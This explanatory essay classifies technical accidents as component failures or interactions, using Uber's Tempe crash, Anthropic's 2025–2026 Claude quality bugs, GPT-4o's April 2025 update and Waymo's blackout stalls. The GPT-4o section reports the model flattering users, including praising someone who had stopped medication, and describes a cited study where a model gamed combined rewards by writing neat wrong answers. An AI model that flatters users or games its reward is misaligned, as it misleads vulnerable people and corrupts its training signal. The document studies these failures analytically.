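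Ordinary reliability engineering also supports the objection. Suppose a manufacturer promises that no more than one valve in 1,000 will stick. Engineers say that a stuck valve has failed, even if the manufacturer has kept the promise. Similarly, "find 99.9 percent of pedestrians" could mean that the detector has to find every pedestrian and that its reliability must be 99.9 percent. On that reading, every miss is a failure, and the invented accident was a component failure accident.

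The comparison with the valve works only if the detector's requirement makes sense without the percentage. The valve's does, because the valve has to open above a certain pressure. For the detector, somebody has to specify which pedestrians it must find, at what distance, in what light and with how much of the body visible, since nobody expects it to find a person standing behind a bus. If the requirement doesn't state these conditions, the percentage has to substitute for them, and we learn little from a single miss. The remedies differ too, since a spare would probably help with the valve but not with the detector.

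However, the conditions in Tempe do little to excuse the failure of Uber's classifier. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving slowly in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. Any sensible list of the conditions in which the classifier should detect a pedestrian would have covered this woman, so it failed by the standard of what people expected.

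But "perception failure" explains only part of the crash. The sensors had detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a car can avoid an object without knowing whether it is a person or a bicycle. Even if it misclassified the object, software that kept the object's past positions might have predicted that it would cross the car's path. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding separate guards, such as a simple emergency braking system, to catch what the main system misses, rather than relying on better classifiers alone. The Volvo had a guard of this kind, but it was switched off.

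### The verdict part by part

Different groups could have changed the parts below independently, or at least without changing all the others.

| Part | What it had to do | What it did | Verdict on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect objects around the car | Detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact | Met its requirements |
| Classifier | Recognise pedestrians, with no stated conditions or accuracy | Never classed her as a pedestrian | Undetermined, or failed if expectations count |
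| Path prediction | Discard past positions when the class changed | Discarded them | Met its requirements |
| Braking logic | Wait one second, then brake hard only if this would prevent the collision | Waited, then began a gentle slowdown | Met its requirements |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Stay off while Uber's system was driving | Stayed off | Met its requirements |
| Operator | Watch the road, leave the phone alone and take over in an emergency | Looked at the phone | Failed |
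| Uber's supervisors | Spot-check the videos of operators, apparently at no fixed interval | Rarely checked them | Undetermined |

The crash as a whole was a mixed case, whether or not the classifier failed. The operator clearly failed, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or reduced the speed of the impact. But the operator's inattention was fatal only because several other parts worked as Uber had designed them. The path prediction discarded the evidence that the woman was crossing, the braking logic relied on an operator it had not alerted, and Volvo's system stayed off.

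This classification depends on listing the parts of Uber's system separately. If the whole driving system were one component that had to avoid pedestrians, both it and its backup, the operator, would have failed. The crash would then be a component failure accident, like the breakdown of two pumps that could each carry the full load. But Uber had not given the system that duty in every emergency. The software was supposed to hold off braking for one second while the operator acted.

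The list leaves out the woman, who broke Arizona law by crossing there. The NTSB found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood and considered it a possible reason she decided to cross in front of the car. Including her would add another departure from a requirement, but the case would still be mixed. Uber could not change how other people used the road, so its engineers had to design for pedestrians who break the rules.

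The NTSB ranks the causes but does not classify the accident. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's changes went well beyond making operators more careful, though the ranking could suggest that this was the main remedy. Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. This required Uber to move its own radars to another frequency and to agree with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority.

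## Three causes behind one decline in Claude's answers in 2025

Uber's classifier misjudged the woman in Tempe because of what it had learned, or failed to learn, from its examples. A language model can start giving worse answers even when nothing it has learned has changed, because its answers also depend on ordinary software that assigns the work to machines and picks each word from the probabilities the model produces. This happened to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes complaints that ranged from a general sense that Claude had got much worse to detailed bug reports.

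Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (17 September 2025) traced the decline in Claude's answers to three overlapping faults. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are versions of Claude.

| Fault | Versions affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, and until 18 September on some platforms | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
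| Stray characters appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | Not published |
| Software chose the wrong words | Haiku 3.5, and perhaps some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, to 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It requires answers of the same quality whichever chip produces them. That requirement covers the whole service, so checking answers against it helps show that something went wrong, but not in which part.

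### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window of a million tokens. From 5 August its routing software sent some ordinary, short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why the answers were worse. Some methods of extending a context window make a model less accurate on short texts, so the servers may have been working as configured.

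On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers. The change accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share. Customers of the cloud services hardly noticed, since the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

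About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30 percent, chance of being affected. The actual chances were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually did too. Some users therefore got many poor answers in a row while others had no trouble.

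The router was required to send short requests to the servers meant for them and did not, so this began as a component failure. The long-context servers may also have failed, if Anthropic required them to handle short requests properly, but that would not change the classification. The surge after 29 August is a mixed case because, going by Anthropic's account, the load balancer worked as required and still turned a small routing fault into a large one.

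### Thai characters in English answers

Claude assigns a probability to every possible next token, and other software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to make them faster then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared in that context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

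This is the clearest component failure of the three, although Anthropic gives the least detail about it. The company does not name the setting or explain how the optimisation went wrong. The setting may have been invalid, or the optimisation may have mishandled a valid one, and either would be a component failure. This would be an interaction accident only if both had met their specifications, and Anthropic's word "misconfiguration" suggests they did not.

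Anthropic had found part of the problem by 30 August. That day the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted a notice in which the company blamed 56.5 hours of poorer answers from Opus 4.1 on an update to its *inference stack*, the software that runs a trained model. Anthropic had already reversed the update for Opus 4.1. The dates match those of the stray characters, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, so the engineers apparently stopped the fault in Opus 4.1 several days before they recognised it in Sonnet 4.

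### Two precisions and a missing token

The third fault has a longer history. To avoid nonsense, the software that picks Claude's tokens chooses only among the most probable ones, usually enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, but in December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that on TPUs it sometimes dropped that token.

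The cause was that one calculation ran at two levels of precision. Claude's programmers had written it in a 16-bit number format called bf16, but the part of the chip that handles long lists of numbers works natively in a 32-bit format, fp32. Converting operations to fp32 can therefore save time. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations and left others in bf16.

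According to a tutorial on precision from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, bf16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading digit and fp32 keeps 23. This means bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512 between 0.25 and 0.5, and the software has to round everything else. In the following invented example, Claude is about to name the colour of the sky.

| Token | Probability in fp32 | The same probability in bf16 |
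|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.4000 | 205/512, or about 0.4004 |
| "grey" | 0.4010 | 205/512, or about 0.4004 |
| All others together | 0.1990 | – |

1. One operation looks for the most probable token in bf16. It finds a tie and takes the first on the list, "blue".
2. Another operation does the same in fp32 and finds "grey".
3. Each answer is correct for the numbers the operation had.
4. Now suppose that the program keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least as high as the fp32 maximum. Both tokens have 0.4004, which is less than 0.4010, so the program discards both, including the most probable one.

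Rounding the same list of numbers can create ties but never reverse their order, so two operations that differ only in how they round will disagree only when the leading tokens are very close. This helps explain why such a fault would show up only occasionally.

The compiler had not malfunctioned. Anthropic eventually concluded that the conversion was the expected behaviour of an option called "xla_allow_excess_precision", which is on by default in Google's public source code for the compiler. The program was also correct if all its operations compared the same numbers. In the terms of assume-guarantee contracts, that assumption was false even though every guarantee held. The missing token of December 2024 was therefore a very small component interaction accident.

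The compiler and the token-selection program belong on the list as separate parts, because Google maintains the compiler and Anthropic wrote the program. If an analyst instead counts all the token-selection software as one part, as with the pair of deadlocked A320 computers, then that part failed, because it did not pick the most probable token at a temperature of zero.

### The bug behind the workaround

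Anthropic's engineers had put in a workaround for the precision mismatch the previous December, so the mismatch did not directly cause the bad answers of August 2025. On 26 August they deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch properly, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in an operation called *approximate top-k*.

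This operation quickly finds the *k* largest numbers in a long list, at the cost of missing a few. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes the method, which has two stages. The software first divides the list into buckets and keeps only the largest number in each, and then it sorts the survivors. A number is lost if a larger one is in the same bucket. If the numbers fall into *B* buckets at random, the *r*-th largest survives with probability

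(1 − 1/*B*)^(*r* − 1)

With 100 buckets, the software keeps the tenth largest number 91 percent of the time, and on average it finds about 96 percent of the top ten. For the largest number, *r* is 1 and the probability is exactly 1, because there is no larger number to displace it.

Anthropic had accepted this approximation because it should have affected only improbable tokens. But on TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip processed at once and how the model was set up. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

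The August fault was a component failure, because the operation lost the largest number, which a correct implementation of its method cannot do. The public documentation is little help in deciding this. The documentation for JAX, the programming library that provides the operation, specifies only approximate results, with a default target of finding 95 percent of the top items. Someone could read that as permission to lose any item, including the largest. A pedestrian detector that is allowed to miss one person in 1,000 raises the same difficulty, but here the method resolves it.

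The faulty operation is a component failure rather than a mixed case, even though the bug surfaced only after a workaround was removed. The workaround was not meant to catch this bug, and once it was gone, the faulty operation was enough to explain the bad answers. Anthropic's third bug therefore has two causes of different kinds, so the engineers fixed them differently. They replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which removed the failed component, and ran more of the surrounding operations in fp32, which removed a source of inconsistency. They accepted a small loss of efficiency.

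| Cause | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Router sends short requests to long-context servers | Component failure |
| Load balancing multiplies the misrouted requests | Mixed |
| Wrong configuration produces stray characters | Component failure |
| Operations at different precisions disagree (December 2024) | Component interaction |
| Approximate top-k loses the most probable token (August 2025) | Component failure |

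### Why nobody separated the causes sooner

Everyone could see that Cloudflare's new proxy had stopped when it crashed, but Claude's servers kept answering, and users saw all the faults as somewhat worse text than usual. Claude's answers vary anyway because the software chooses tokens at random, and in early August Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual feedback.

The symptoms also varied by version and platform. The top-k bug could spoil one answer to a prompt but not the next answer to the same prompt, and it appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance.

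Symptoms similar to the stray Thai characters can have other causes, which limits their value as a clue. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with the Codex team, 2025) reports that the model sometimes switched languages in mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. The cause was a bug in software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team found several small faults behind the complaints, including slightly worse results on some older hardware, but no single large one.

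Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on a small group of users. Anthropic says these evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A rare fault also changes an average score very little. Suppose, hypothetically, that Claude answers 80 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly on the proper servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, its average score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. The random error in a score based on *n* questions is about √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*), so the fall would exceed twice that error only in a test of more than about 250,000 questions.

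In the worst hour, when 16 percent of requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen by 3.2 points, and 625 questions would have been enough to detect the drop. But a test can detect a routing fault only if its questions pass through the router that customers use. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on the live service and to develop evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones.

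Reading the bad conversations would have been a more direct way to investigate the bugs, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not reported. Although the rules protect customers, they kept engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic distinguished the causes gradually. On 9 September, it described two separate bugs, the routing fault and the token selection fault, in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the token selection fault.

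### The same pattern in 2026

In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again describes three separate changes whose combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. This time the servers that run the model were unaffected, and the causes were in the product built on top of them.

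One cause was a deliberate choice. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the change had made answers slightly less intelligent and delays much shorter. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Every part did what its makers wanted, so there was no component failure, but calling this an interaction accident would not explain much either, because users were objecting to the requirement itself.

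On 26 March engineers released a change that should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it deleted the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. By the three-question test this was a component failure, because Claude Code was supposed to request one deletion but kept requesting more, and the interface carried out the requests. Anthropic's description sounds more like an interaction accident, since it places the bug "at the intersection of" Claude Code's context management, its programming interface and the model's extended reasoning.

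The last change is a better candidate for an interaction accident. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. But combined with other changes to Claude's instructions, the new line made Claude worse at programming, and its score fell 3 percent on one evaluation in a broader set run later. Claude was following its instructions, and the harm came from how they worked together. Anthropic now tests the effect of each line of the instructions on each version of the model.

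### What outsiders can check

The verdicts above depend on Anthropic's account, because it is the only source for the internal mechanisms in Claude's case, whereas federal investigators of the Tempe crash had the car's own data. Outsiders can confirm that the compiler option is on by default and that approximate top-k works as described, but not the shares of traffic, the wrong configuration, or that there were only three faults. Anthropic's dates also differ slightly from one another, though not in ways that affect any verdict. For example, the token-selection bug ends on 5 September in the incident log, but in the post-mortem engineers reversed the change on the 4th.

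Some users suspected that the decline was deliberate and that Anthropic was quietly serving a weaker model to save money. The company denied it, writing in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being believed, but its account is detailed and often embarrassing, which makes it somewhat more credible. The lower reasoning default of March 2026 shows why the exact wording of the denial matters. Anthropic did not alter the model, and it told users about the new setting, but it knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed. After that episode, one user quoted in Fortune (2026) said they appreciated the post-mortem but did not trust that Anthropic had found everything.

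Such doubts are easier to test for Codex, because OpenAI publishes the source code of the program that users install. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traced a fault to a security measure in that program. The measure had been there since 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI's team reported finding no single large cause. The developer published measurements and a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day. The software that routes Claude's requests and picks its tokens is private, so a customer who suspects a fourth fault can only report the symptoms and wait for Anthropic to investigate.

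## GPT-4o's flattery and training changes that each looked good alone

Claude's answers got worse in 2025 because of faults in the software around the model, which had not changed. Four months earlier, OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with people or praise them when it should correct them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the users' reports. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

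### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, gives these dates:

1. On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began to release the update, and by Friday every user had it.
2. By Sunday 27 April, usage data and complaints had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
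3. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI builds such updates with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. This update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

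The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in a trial with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers had made many candidate versions, and that people in the trial liked one called HH best and were more likely to come back to it daily.

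The user trial was a weak check on flattery because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably pass.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and launched the update because users liked it. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning before the release, when the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

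OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### How adding rewards can favour flattery

The usual way to combine reward signals, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), is a weighted sum:

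R = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is one signal's score for a response, and each *w* is the weight engineers give that signal. OpenAI says the relative weighting of its signals shapes the model's behaviour, but it has not published a formula.

In the following invented example, a user shows a model a business plan with a serious flaw. The original training signal measures accuracy. Engineers are considering adding two more, one for how much users like an answer and one for how well it fits the model's memory of the user. All three signals have a weight of 1.

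| Answer | Accuracy | Liking | Fit | Accuracy + liking | Accuracy + fit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tactful correction | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Flattery | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

The blunt correction scores highest on accuracy alone. Adding either new signal by itself puts the tactful correction first, which is an improvement, so engineers who tested the two changes separately would approve both. Adding both puts flattery first. Flattery scores five points lower than the tactful correction on accuracy but three points higher on each new signal, so it overtakes the tactful correction only when both signals are added.

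Training shifts probabilities gradually rather than simply picking the highest-scoring answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that weak training pressure makes a model agree more with a user's false belief if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. If the invented model starts out giving all three answers equally often, the two corrections average 11 points with one new signal, and flattery gets 10. With both new signals, the corrections average 12.5 and flattery gets 16, so training makes flattery more common.

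Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed a related problem in a real model, which they trained on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Each reward measured something worthwhile, but the model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

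Unlike in the invented example, a correct, well-formatted answer of suitable length would still have received the highest total reward, but format and length were easier to learn than correctness. Once most answers were wrong, the model had few correct ones to learn from. Adding up rewards can therefore fail either because a bad answer gets the highest total or because training stalls before the model learns to produce the good one.

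### The model as one component

Two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) had published a rule against sycophancy in the 11 April version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Under this rule, the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It should not change its statements of fact to suit the user's opinion, and when someone asks for a critique, it should give firm feedback rather than hand out praise.

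If we treat the model as one component, that component failed. The rule against flattery covered ordinary conversations. Explicit instructions can override such a rule, but a user who sounds proud of a bad plan hasn't given any. The rule sets no permitted rate of flattery, so a single fawning answer would be as hard to judge as a single pedestrian missed by Uber's classifier. But OpenAI concluded that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic and withdrew it.

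The version that OpenAI restored may have broken the rule too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March update called GG, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April changes can therefore explain why the flattery got worse, but not all of the flattery.

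It is harder to say whether the people who approved the release failed. OpenAI's procedure did not require them to stop a launch when expert testers felt uneasy, and the formal tests had gone well. The company has since said it will block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good.

### The training signals as components

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) would object to an analysis that stops at the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies Leveson's ideas to AI and argues that benchmarks, including those for safety and alignment, test the properties of a component. Good results are necessary, but they do not establish that the whole system is safe. This also holds for a *foundation model*, a large model that people adapt to many uses. Kroll and colleagues say that treating it as one component only combines many components, inputs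 and human decisions into one, even though it may seem to leave fewer interactions to worry about.

GPT-4o supports the second point better than the first. If OpenAI's reward signals are treated as separate components, each may have done its job. The ratings signal measured what users liked, and the primary signal still scored answers as before but had less influence on the total. On this view, in contract terms, every part met its guarantee, but the guarantees together were too weak to rule out flattery. That would make the episode a component interaction accident. However, OpenAI's offline tests examined the finished model, after the signals had interacted. A sycophancy benchmark, which is a component test by Kroll and colleagues' definition, would probably have caught the problem.

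One reply to Kroll and colleagues is that the inner parts of a trained model have no requirements of their own. Training adjusts all the model's internal numbers together, and no engineer has assigned honesty to one group of them and warmth to another. If so, someone applying the three-question test could name the parts but would have no requirements to check them against.

This is true of the finished model, but the training signals are separate from it. An engineer can give a signal two answers and see which it scores higher, so it could be tested against a written requirement. Whether it passes depends on what the requirement is. In the invented example, the liking signal scores flattery at 6 and the tactful correction at 3. It passes if the requirement was only to predict what users like, and fails if the requirement was never to score flattery above an honest answer. The closest OpenAI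 has come to publishing a requirement is a remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which explains why the signal is useful but not what it had to do.

Kroll and colleagues would probably blame the missing requirements on the developers. They criticise the AI field for abandoning traditional requirements engineering on the assumption that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. They recommend *traceability*, keeping records that let an investigator trace a system's behaviour back to a requirement or a decision. A record of why OpenAI added the ratings signal, and what the signal was supposed to leave unchanged, could settle how to classify the case.

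| Parts on the list | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The published rule against sycophancy | Component failure |
| Each training signal | Measure one quality correctly | Component interaction, if each did so |
| Each training signal | None published | Undetermined |

Ladkin argued that whether an accident counts as component failure or component interaction depends on which parts are listed as components. There is a good case for listing the training signals separately, since OpenAI's engineers could change them independently. But only the model had a published requirement, so component failure is the firmer verdict. Interaction between the signals plausibly explains how the model came to fail.

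### Removing one change at a time

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation than the second, saying that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that teams inside the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation resembles the second account, because a weight can be too heavy only in relation to the others. Doubling every weight in a sum leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The remaining disagreement is over whether memory, fresher data and the other changes also contributed.

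There is some evidence that they could have. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people in three public preference datasets chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often warranted. The researchers also gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a paragraph describing the user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The experiment used synthetic users, so it doesn't show what memory did in April 2025.

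However, Shapira and colleagues found that a preference signal alone can reward false agreement. They tested publicly available reward models, programs trained to predict what people prefer, on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30 to 40 percent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user.

Retraining the model with one change removed at a time is the direct way to settle the matter. With two changes, the results would distinguish three explanations.

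| Version | Both changes were needed | Feedback alone was enough, memory was not | Either change was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | Flatters | Flatters | Flatters |
| Without the feedback change | Does not | Does not | Flatters |
| Without the memory change | Does not | Flatters | Flatters |
| Neither change | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The last column is easy to misread because removing either change alone makes no difference, so both can look harmless. Testing every combination of *n* changes avoids this mistake but requires 2ⁿ versions of the model, or eight for the three changes that OpenAI named. Since GG was apparently sycophantic too, the tests would have to measure how much each version flattered users.

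Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed on a small model how to isolate the effect of a single training change. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether an AI judge rewarded a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. They chose 20 values because they were likely to encourage agreement. In all 20 pairs, the model rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model rewarded for its opposite. The average gap was 0.34 percentage points after ten training steps and 2.95 after 1,000, so a short trial of a new reward signal could easily miss its effect.

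Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Running the new model with the old message would show how much of the flattery came from the message, and would need no retraining. OpenAI says that changing the system prompt on the Sunday night removed much of the harm, but this doesn't establish that the original message caused the flattery, because a new instruction can also suppress flattery that came from training.

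OpenAI published no such comparison in either account. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had released only high-level summaries and had not arranged for independent verification.

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported an audit of why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Engineers compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words, and checked how each reward signal scored them. A signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with the words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Applying the same method to pairs of flattering and honest answers would show which of the signals used in April 2025 scored flattery higher, and by how much.

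## Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, followed the same cautious rule, and some stopped at intersections and stayed there. Like the training changes OpenAI combined, which had each looked good alone, this rule had worked well as long as only a few cars needed it at a time.

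### From dark signals to blocked streets

The main record of the day is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers must. In some cases, the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant, a person in a distant office who checks that it is safe to cross. The car waits for the answer, which usually arrives soon.

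The times below come from the filing, except those of the mayor's messages, which come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

1. The first signals went dark around noon. For several hours, Waymo's cars crossed them without notable trouble.
2. At about 3 pm Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number, and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at intersections and added to the congestion.
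4. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire.
5. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service.
6. At 8:24 pm the co-chief executive wrote to the mayor that all the blocked locations were clear. The service resumed the next day in most areas.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules count as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops were due to congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals.

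Waymo said three days after the outage, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four signals crossed.

Only a small share of the stops were long, but those did harm. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing by a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The summary also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

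The Voice of San Francisco reports from the same hearing that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

### How the backlog grew

Neither the filing nor the blog post gives the number of requests the cars made or how long the answers took, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 remote assistants are available for San Francisco, and each needs one minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute.

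| Situation | Requests per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | An assistant answers at once |
| Power cut in one neighbourhood | 12 | An assistant answers almost at once |
| Power cut across a third of the city | 30 | The backlog grows by 10 cars a minute |

The backlog grows more slowly over time because waiting cars make no new requests. Suppose there are 300 cars, each making one request for every ten minutes it spends moving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Once 100 cars are waiting, the other 200 make 20 requests a minute, so the backlog stays at 100 cars and each new request takes 100/20 = 5 minutes to answer. In general, if *N* cars each make *r* requests a minute while moving, and the staff can answer *c* requests a minute, the backlog settles at *N* − *c*/*r* cars.

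Waiting cars also crowd the streets, which may make each request harder to judge. If each request takes an assistant 90 seconds instead of 60, the staff can answer only 13.3 a minute. The backlog then settles at about 167 cars, more than half the fleet, and the wait rises from 5 minutes to 12.5.

Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) explains the real event in much the same way. Every system has finite resources, and the risk of running out is easy to overlook because it happens only under heavy load. According to Waymo's blog post, the confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages. In the example, the staff answer promptly whether they get one request a minute or 12, so a small outage gives the company little warning of what will happen at 30 a minute.

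Staffing based on average demand can be far too low for a blackout. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that assumes a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. At that rate, one fully occupied assistant could serve more than 4,700 cars. In the hypothetical blackout, one assistant can serve only ten moving cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, an actual ratio of about 43 cars per assistant.

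*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) had already estimated how many remote operators a driverless taxi fleet would need if requests came in bursts.

A staff shortage may not have been the only cause. According to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a company spokesperson first said that the outage's effect on local connectivity had also delayed some confirmations. In a filing a month later, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention connectivity. If lost connections contributed to the delays, extra assistants would have helped less than the example suggests.

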